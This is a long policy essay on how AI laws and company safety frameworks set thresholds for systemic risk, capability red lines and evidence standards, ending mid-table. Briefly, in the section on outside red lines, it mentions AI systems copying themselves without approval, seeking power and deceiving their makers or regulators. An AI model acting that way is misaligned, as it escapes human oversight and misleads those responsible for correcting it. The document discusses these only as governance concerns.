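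Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. The European Union's 2026 amendments cite the "widespread use" of systems that make them and describe the result as "abuse at scale", particularly against women. The harm to each victim can be severe and lasting, but it involves neither mass casualties nor property damage. It is also unclear whether image generators count as general-purpose models under the AI Act.

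Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, can harm users one at a time. If a chatbot with 45 million monthly users, the number at which the EU's heaviest rules for online platforms begin, seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each month, it would harm 450 people a month. That rate is invented, and a real one would be difficult to measure because many people who use these chatbots may already be lonely or unwell. To measure the harm a chatbot causes, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

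The American laws leave out specialised biological models, even though these could contribute to the mass deaths the laws are meant to prevent. A model that designs proteins could in principle help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but it doesn't have the "generality of output" that California and New York require. It would probably also fall below their compute thresholds, and no state law kept the lower threshold that President Biden's executive order set for such models. California's legislature acknowledged that it might need to cover other models later, but it mentioned only general models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier.

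### The dispute over the Code's list

In March 2025, the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice put risks to fundamental rights on a list of risks that companies could consider, separate from the four they had to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, called this a step backwards in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Companies had to define an unacceptable level only for the four mandatory risks, so they did not have to set one for risks to fundamental rights.

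The drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that the remaining risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The open letter's signatories also disputed the argument that the Code would be easier to follow if it resembled companies' existing safety frameworks. They replied that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited did not meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

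The signatories, who wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission, included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, the children's charity 5Rights and the European Writers' Council. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act had already sent the Commission their own letter, which became public on 25 March. They argued that the Act's definition did not need further narrowing.

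The dispute is largely about what "specific" means. The Act offers support for the drafters' reading, since its definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks. The recital also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT concludes that the Code should consider the scale of a model's effects, whether or not the danger comes from a new ability.

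CDT also argues that discrimination can depend on capability. It cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If this holds for frontier models, some discrimination would be a systemic risk even on the drafters' reading. Experiments could settle whether it holds, but not whether a law on advanced models should also deal with a bias that is equally strong in small ones.

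The final Code, from July 2025, gave the critics part of what they wanted. Companies must now draw on examples such as discrimination and intimate images when they list possible risks. But the Code kept the same four mandatory risks and the same test that allows a company to rule out the others. In a statement with the final text, the chairs of the drafting group, who had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

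### The case for several layers of rules

Defenders of a short list reply that compute thresholds are only one part of AI law. The thresholds pick out the few models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. It makes sense to require the developer of such a model to test it before release and keep its parameters secure, because the developer is in the best position to do both.

Many other harms depend on how people use a model. One customer may use it to write birthday poems and another to rank job applicants. The employer knows what the tool decides and can compare the results for men and women, while the developer may not know that the employer exists. A law on hiring tools can also cover small models, which a compute threshold would miss no matter how many harms the legislature added to its list.

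The same reasoning applies to copyright, privacy and liability. An author whose book a company copied has the same complaint whether the company trained a large model or a small one. The EU therefore requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data even from developers whose models used far less than 10^25 operations, and its data-protection law has no compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act adds to the duties in other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies in place, but it doesn't give victims a new right to sue, so they must sue under another law.

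Regulators would also have less time for each harm if they had to check every large model for discrimination, mental-health effects and copyright problems as well as pathogen and cyberattack risks. Someone can therefore believe that discrimination is a serious harm and still want to keep it out of a law with a compute threshold.

American states have been adding other layers. California alone passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Some states have focused on companion chatbots, mental-health treatment or automated decisions instead of frontier models (ZwillGen, 2025). These measures support the argument for layers, but they protect people only in the states that adopt them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53, by contrast, covers about five to eight companies.

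### What the other layers cover

In the EU, the main rules for hiring tools are the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendments delayed. According to the National Law Review, the duties for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

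Many existing systems have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A company that installs a hiring tool in 2027 could use it for years without these duties applying, and a benefits office could do so until August 2030.

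The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule. Applying the duties on time would have left companies unsure how to meet them, but the delay leaves job applicants with less protection. Discrimination remains illegal in the meantime, but a rejected applicant has to suspect bias and find evidence of it without the checks that the high-risk rules will require. The amendments let more companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias, though Orrick points out that they don't require any company to do so.

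Some gaps will remain after the high-risk rules take effect. CDT notes that a system's provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may be unable to correct a bias in the model itself. Under the third draft of the Code, the model's developer didn't have to tell the firm how it had checked the training data for bias, so each company could regard the bias as the other's problem.

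CDT found similar gaps in other laws that the drafters had cited. Regulators decide case by case whether data-protection law applies to a model. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act requires one, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines.

That last gap has narrowed since CDT wrote. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, and the 2026 amendments make that law's risk assessments the starting point for AI systems that belong to its largest category of services. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group, so one office can examine both the model and the product. A companion app with 5 million users in the EU would still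 be too small for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, and if it ran on an unrelated company's model, a national authority would usually supervise it.

The ban on sexual deepfakes is the best example of the kind of layer that defenders of this approach have in mind. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments prohibit companies from offering AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system designed for something else if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law if they use any system for this purpose. The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies equally to a small "nudifier" app and a leading laboratory's product.

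Legislators had to weigh the harm to victims against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They exempted cartoons, images made with consent and some medical uses, and allowed developers to keep building image generators if their products have adequate safeguards. But they adopted the ban only after such systems were widely used. Other layers can cover a harm that the thresholds leave out, but people may suffer it for years before legislators act.

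The layers cover specialised biological models less well. A ban on intimate images or a rule for hiring tools doesn't apply to a model that designs proteins, and none of the eight main changes Orrick lists in the 2026 amendments concerns such models. This gap is harder for defenders of the layers to justify, because they can't say that the harm is too small or too gradual for a law on catastrophes.

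### Using the number of users

Lawmakers could cover more of the excluded harms by regulating models based on how many people use them. The AI Act already allows this to some extent. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, and the number of users is one of the criteria. It must also presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

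Röttger and colleagues propose measuring a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly. Companies that offer the model through an app, website or API would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the reported numbers for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect companies to start reporting at some thousands of users, and suggest that reach might count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions.

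Take an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. Three companies offer it, and they report 1.2 million, 700,000 and 500,000 users in the EU:

1,200,000 + 700,000 + 500,000 = 2.4 million users

The model would exceed a limit of 2 million users, even though no single company had that many. The total might count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

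Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias that barely affects any one person. A chatbot might lean slightly to one side whenever people ask about a political issue. If it had 20 million users and changed the mind of one in 1,000, it would change 20,000 minds. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are "almost certainly materialising right now". Weapons and cyberattacks could do much more harm, but experts disagree about how likely that is. Deciding which kind of harm deserves more of a regulator's time requires a value judgment as well as a forecast.

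A user count would cover popular chatbots that are well behind the frontier, including some companion chatbots. It would do little about the other excluded harms. If 500 recruiters use a model to assess 5 million applicants, its reach is 500, because the applicants never interact with it. Röttger and colleagues leave out this indirect exposure because counting it would include almost every internet user. A deepfake app with 50,000 users and a protein model with a few hundred would also stay below a limit in the millions.

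The duties might not fit the new models either. Röttger and colleagues think that most of the Code's commitments could apply to bias, since a company can test for it and report the results. But the Code lets a company rule out risks that aren't specific to high-impact capabilities. A model could enter the systemic-risk class because its biases reach millions of people, and the company could then assess whether it helps with pathogens and cyberattacks but not whether it is biased. For a user count to achieve its purpose, the Commission would probably need to change the Code too.

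Röttger and colleagues list several other drawbacks without weighing them. More companies would have to comply, the law might lose its focus on the most dangerous models, and the regulator would need experts on social harms as well as on security. Rules about political or cultural bias would also be more controversial than rules about nerve gas. The proposal would extend the duties to more companies, whereas the Code's chairs wanted the Commission to limit them to a handful of frontier developers.

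A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), suggests testing directly for harmful behaviour as well as general ability. A model with unremarkable scores in mathematics and programming might still help with a cyberattack, and a direct test could reveal this. To limit the cost, Vanschoren would reserve the most demanding tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend to use in high-risk fields. The second condition could cover a weaker general-purpose model if a company meant to use it for hiring. But tests for harm are less mature than tests for ability. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and cautions that many such tests examine only a narrow problem or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

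## How capability red lines are worded

California and the EU require the largest developers to assess whether a model could help with a biological attack, but they leave the developers to decide how much help is too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a red line for biological weapons into a safety policy. Small differences in their wording can determine whether a company has to add safeguards or stop work on a model.

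### The biological thresholds, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each set one red line for known weapons and another for new ones. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, new weapons | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself with laboratory tools |
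| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Not stated |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Enables the expert to develop the weapon, or completes the whole process |
| How severe the harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Known biological or chemical threats | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | For an expert's new weapon, comparable to the US health agency CDC's most dangerous class of agents |
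| What follows | Keep or improve current filters, access controls and security | Strong safeguards before release, and security during development | The same protections over more uses, plus advice to policymakers | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the people a model might help by their resources rather than their training. A model crosses the line if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This wording covers a virologist with no money, whereas OpenAI's wording does not because it refers to novices.

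The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of person. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from a model, so its size depends on what the person could have used instead. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of completing a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, a 5 percent chance with last year's AI models and a 6 percent chance with a new one. The new model provides five percentage points of uplift over the 2021 tools but only one point over last year's models. If each company compared each new model only with the previous one, the novice's chance could rise to 20 percent without any single release adding much.

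OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents that, but it may require a company to restrict a model even when people can already get the same help elsewhere. Tests can measure uplift against either baseline. Choosing between them means deciding whether a company should answer for everything AI has made possible or only for what its latest model adds.

"Significantly" and "meaningfully" are harder to define precisely. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the chance triples, but nearly all novices still fail. An increase from 20 to 25 percent is smaller in relative terms, but five more people in every hundred succeed. Neither company has defined which of these changes would count as significant or meaningful. Anthropic's line for new weapons is more concrete, because evaluators can ask whether a team with the model still needs to recruit a specialist. A footnote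 gives "hundreds" as an example of the number of such specialists.

A single verb can also make a red line much narrower. A model reaches OpenAI's High line for cyberattacks only if it can automate attacks or the discovery and use of security flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that AI might massively help human hackers before it automates their work.

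The companies also define the harms very differently. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses California's lower figures in a separate document.

### One model, two verdicts

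Suppose a developer builds a model that explains known laboratory methods well but is poor at original research. Compared with the tools of 2021, it triples a biology graduate's chance of making a known toxin that could kill 300 people. On a plain reading, the model crosses OpenAI's High line because it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. That reading is open to dispute, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of victims. The model may not cross Anthropic's line for known weapons, because 300 deaths are far from global destabilisation.

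Suppose a second model is excellent at research but writes in a way only specialists can follow. It helps one of the world's leading experts design a new pathogen as dangerous as smallpox, but a well-funded team without such an expert still fails. This model crosses OpenAI's Critical line, which covers help to an expert. It doesn't cross Anthropic's line for new weapons, because it can't replace the expert. It also doesn't cross OpenAI's High line, because novices can't use it, although OpenAI presumably meant any Critical model to be High too.

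OpenAI would have to halt development of the second model, while Anthropic's biological lines would require nothing new. Anthropic's wording makes sense if the main danger comes from groups that have money but can't find a willing expert. OpenAI's wording also covers the rare expert who wants to build a weapon. Intelligence agencies might be able to say which kind of attacker is more common, but a company would still have to decide how rare a kind of attacker must be before it can be left out of the red lines.

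### What a company does after the line

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model has crossed a line and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that weakening them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

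*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if others don't.

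Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. For example, if three developers each create a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 3 percent. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2 percent. But if its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and that rival's risk rises to 2.5 percent, the total becomes about 3.5 percent.

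Whether customers would move like this is a question of fact, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". There is also a disagreement that no forecast can resolve, between people who think it is wrong to create a serious risk even if someone else would otherwise create a larger one and people who think only the total risk matters.

Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both commitments apply to models that can automate AI research, so crossing a biological line wouldn't trigger them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

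OpenAI has had to apply its Critical level for cyberattacks to a real model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI decides for itself when safeguards are adequate, so the same wording could lead to a pause of two weeks or two years.

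### Lines that have moved

Both companies have revised their red lines several times. The last column of the table gives the apparent effect of each change, though the companies didn't always describe the changes that way.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic made the ability to copy itself and adapt a prompt for further tests instead of an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not need those safeguards | Looser |
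| March 2025 | Anthropic added a line for models that substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than its existing protections | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, and much of the problem needs a response from society | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research | Nobody can fully study them without classified information | Looser |
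| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its line for new chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic decided that its line for automated AI research is not crossed if AI merely keeps overall progress steady | The line is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement | Looser |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion after adopting five tests for which abilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last test makes sudden disasters more likely to qualify than slow damage to public debate, much as California's single-incident rule does. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the explanation entirely unconvincing and argued that although society may need to respond to AI persuasion, OpenAI must still deal with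 it. OpenAI's original Critical line described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which would be alarming even if it didn't kill thousands of people.

Some revisions show how hard it is to write a line that means what its drafters intended. Anthropic first defined dramatic progress in AI research as two years of progress in one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the growth of AI abilities or merely doubling researchers' productivity, according to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic chose the first meaning in April, and in July it had to decide how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

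A company may revise a red line to correct an error or to allow its next product, and the stated reason may look the same in both cases. The timing of the revision provides some evidence of the motive. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached one. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but a company that rewrites its limits when a model is finished or nearly finished knows what it would lose under each version.

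### Red lines proposed by outsiders

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The others were that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers or regulators about these dangers.

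The Beijing line on weapons doesn't distinguish novices from experts or name a baseline, so a company would have to settle those points before testing a model against it. The scientists meant it as a limit that no system should cross, so its consequences are stricter than those of OpenAI's High line, which a model can reach and still be released with enough safeguards. Unlike the biological lines, which concern what a system can do, the line on seeking power concerns what it does, so a model that could acquire power but never tried would not cross it.

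The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. It gave only examples of what the limits might cover and left the wording to governments. A vague text is easier to sign, but it can hide disagreement. Two governments might both support a ban on AI that "substantially" helps people make weapons, even though one takes the word to mean doubling the chance of success and the other multiplying it by a hundred.

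Raman and colleagues at Berkeley supply some of the missing detail. They recommend defining "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk against an appropriate base case, and estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. Their definition of intolerable risk is also much wider than the companies'. It includes severe harm to human rights, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They first considered only malicious uses, but widened the definition after workshop participants argued that the most likely harms would build up gradually, for example through large-scale discrimination. The wider definition covers harms that OpenAI's five tests exclude, but it is harder to apply because people disagree about which changes in social norms are unwelcome.

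### Limits on risk instead of ability

All the biological lines above, with the partial exception of Google DeepMind's, describe help that could lead to a disaster without putting a number on the chance that it will. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that this can make a line too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model or society may have good defences. It can also make lines inconsistent. A company might accept a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster from cyberattacks but only one in a million from pathogens, without having decided to treat the two differently.

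Other industries set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's chance of being killed by it is above one in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

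Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly probability of one in 10,000 that a given AI model leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

Expected deaths: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 per year

If ten companies each release a model at the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about one in 1,000 each year and about 1 percent over a decade. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together.

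Koessler and colleagues suggest using such a limit to work out where a capability threshold should be. Assume that 20 groups try to carry out this kind of attack each year, and that each has a one in a million chance of success without AI. If x is a group's chance of success with the model, then:

Added yearly probability ≈ 20 × (x − 0.000001)

20 × (x − 0.000001) = 0.0001

x = 0.000006

A model then reaches the capability line if it raises a group's chance from one in a million to six in a million, which gives "significantly help" a definite meaning. The safeguards also have a definite value, because if they stop nine out of ten groups from getting any help, the company can release a more capable model, one that would raise the chance to 51 in a million for a group that gets through.

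The calculation also shows why nobody relies on such limits yet. No laboratory study could tell a chance of one in a million from six in a million. With 200 groups instead of 20, the line would move to 1.5 in a million. Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable". So for now, they want companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not to determine them, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

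They also warn that a company without a risk limit can look at a risk estimate after training an expensive model and conclude that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, but gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

A regulator could not arrive at one in 10,000 from estimates alone, even if they were perfect. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing the number and call them normative, meaning that they depend on values.

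One value judgment is how to weigh harms against benefits. The model in the example adds 0.1 expected deaths a year. If it also helps researchers develop a drug that saves 50 people a year, adding up lives strongly favours release. But the people killed in an attack would not be the patients who needed the drug, and they never agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered for others' benefit could still oppose releasing the model. Anthropic has committed to explaining in its regular risk reports whether its models' benefits justify their risks, which lets readers see how the company weighs them but leaves the judgment to the company.

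Another question is how much the cost of safeguards should count. Companies in many industries must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose a safeguard costs €20 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the attack from 8 to 2 in 100,000. Under this standard, a company would usually have to adopt it unless €20 million a year is grossly more than that reduction is worth.

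Deaths averted: 0.00006 × 1,000 = 0.06 per year

Cost per death averted: €20 million ÷ 0.06 ≈ €333 million

Most regulators would probably call that grossly disproportionate. If the attack would kill a million people, the same safeguard would cost about €333,000 per death averted, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. Critics of the practicability rule say that it is vague and can stifle innovation. Constantin reports that one real safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' internal activity, adds about 20 percent to the computation. Engineers can measure that overhead but can't say how large a risk would justify it.

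The third is what to do when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose experts think the yearly probability of the attack is between one in a million and one in 1,000, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The median is about 3 in 100,000, well below the limit of one in 10,000. The average is about 14 in 100,000, which is above the limit because the few high values raise it, and the upper end of the range is ten times the limit.

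On the same evidence, the regulator would therefore allow release if it used the middle estimate and forbid it if it used the average. A cautious regulator might compare the upper end of the range with the limit, which would rule out many safe models. Raman and colleagues' margins of safety tend toward this cautious approach. More research would narrow the range, but a company that wants to release the model this year has to choose before the research is done.

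### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice leaves these choices to the companies that sign it. Each company must describe and justify how it decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it defines risk levels mainly by a model's capabilities and can add estimates of risk. It must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and it may not go ahead with a model if it finds the risks unacceptable.

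One company could set its limit on the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people at one in 10,000, and another could set it at one in a million. The Code doesn't specify a limit, so both could comply if they justified their choices, even though the first accepts a hundred times as much risk. The AI Office can question a weak justification, but it has no official number to compare a company's limit with.

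The case for leaving the criteria open is partly practical. A single limit would depend on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, and officials would have to write it before they understood the newest models, while developers already have the models and the test results. Allowing different criteria also lets regulators see which ones work before making any compulsory. Companies still have limited freedom, because the AI Act requires measures under the Code to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

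A company keeps the profits from its model while the public bears most of the harm from an attack, so the company has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Anthropic partly agrees. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

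Regulators could set the acceptable risk of deaths themselves and let each company work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep its model below that level. A company could then meet the limit with a weaker model or stronger safeguards.

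## How much evidence shows that a red line has been crossed

Even a precisely worded red line leaves open how sure a developer must be that a model has crossed it. Evaluators might estimate a 5 percent chance that a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and the developer must then decide whether to add safeguards. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone can make such a decision without judging how bad each possible mistake would be. They use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

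### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgments. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want to be very confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

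Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it 99 percent probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If the scientist gives only a single verdict that the batch is safe or unsafe, it can't suit both of them.

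Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that this was among the most serious difficulties for his account and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

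Jeffrey's division of labour is useful for red lines. An evaluator could report the 5 percent to two companies with similar models. One might go ahead because it plans to give access only to a few vetted laboratories. The other might hold back because it plans to publish its model's parameters and could never recall the copies. But this only moves the value judgment from the evaluator to the companies, and each must still decide whether to go ahead. Jeffrey made a similar point about skating on a frozen lake. Someone betting that the ice will hold can stake less money if they are less sure, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". A developer has slightly more choice than the skater because it can release a model in stages, but each stage needs its own decision.

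The division of labour is also less clear in practice, because the company that makes the decision often runs the tests too. Its safety policy requires it to say whether the model has reached the line, so someone at the company has to decide whether 5 percent counts as a yes.

### The probability at which to act

Jeffrey's method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. To apply this to a red line, let p be the probability that the model has crossed the line, F how bad a false alarm would be, and M how bad a miss would be.

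Expected cost of declaring the line crossed: (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of not declaring it crossed: p × M

Declaring is better when p × M > (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose two company directors accept the evaluators' figure of 5 percent and agree that a false alarm would cost €10 million, but disagree about how bad a miss would be.

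| | Director A: a miss is 99 times as bad | Director B: a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | €990 million | €40 million |
| Probability needed to declare the line crossed | 1% | 20% |
| Expected cost of declaring it, at 5% | €9.5 million | €9.5 million |
| Expected cost of not declaring it, at 5% | €49.5 million | €2 million |
| Verdict | Crossed | Not crossed |

Both directors have read the tests correctly. If they disagree because they value lives differently, further tests can settle the disagreement only by moving the probability below 1 percent or above 20 percent.

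M should include only the harm that safeguards would prevent, minus what the safeguards cost. With that adjustment, the rule is the earlier formula for deciding which models to oversee, applied to a single model. F depends on what the company has to do after declaring the line crossed. Filters on biological questions cost much less than a halt to development, so they require less evidence. Director B might accept filters at a 5 percent probability that the line has been crossed but refuse a halt even at 30 percent.

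Sometimes evaluators can't defend any probability. For such cases, Jeffrey discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome of declaring is F and the worst outcome of not declaring is M. Both directors think a miss is worse, so they would declare the line crossed for every model that the tests had not completely cleared. Jeffrey considered the rule too pessimistic as a general policy but thought it might suit some decisions, though he had no account of which ones.

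### Value judgments made during the research

The evaluators' 5 percent already reflects some value judgments. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument from the final verdict to the earlier choices scientists make when they pick a method, classify data and interpret results.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers, so pathologists re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. Each of the three examinations produced a different tumour count. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides and decided by majority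 vote.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave the public exposed. Researchers often hide which animals received the chemical to keep such judgments from being biased, but that didn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

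Each dose group had 50 rats, too few to detect an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred, so a dose that appeared safe might have had effects too rare for the study to find. Larger groups would have reduced both false alarms and misses, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

This is a harder problem for Jeffrey than Rudner's objection. The doctor and the vet can apply their own values to a probability, but they can't see the borderline slides behind it or reclassify them. Douglas concludes that scientists have to consider the consequences of error themselves, because nobody else can.

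Douglas (2009), in a book on science and policy, adds that making a scientific claim is an action, and that scientists are as responsible for their actions as anyone else. She argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence, because wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. By this standard, a company may require strong proof before it calls its model dangerous, if it can defend the risk this creates, but it may not dismiss an alarming test result because a launch is close.

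### The same choices in an AI evaluation

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require some of the same skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that before evaluators choose these tasks, they have to quantify words such as "meaningfully" and list the weapons that count.

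Most of the later choices make one kind of mistake more likely and the other less likely.

| Choice | Option with fewer misses | Option with fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
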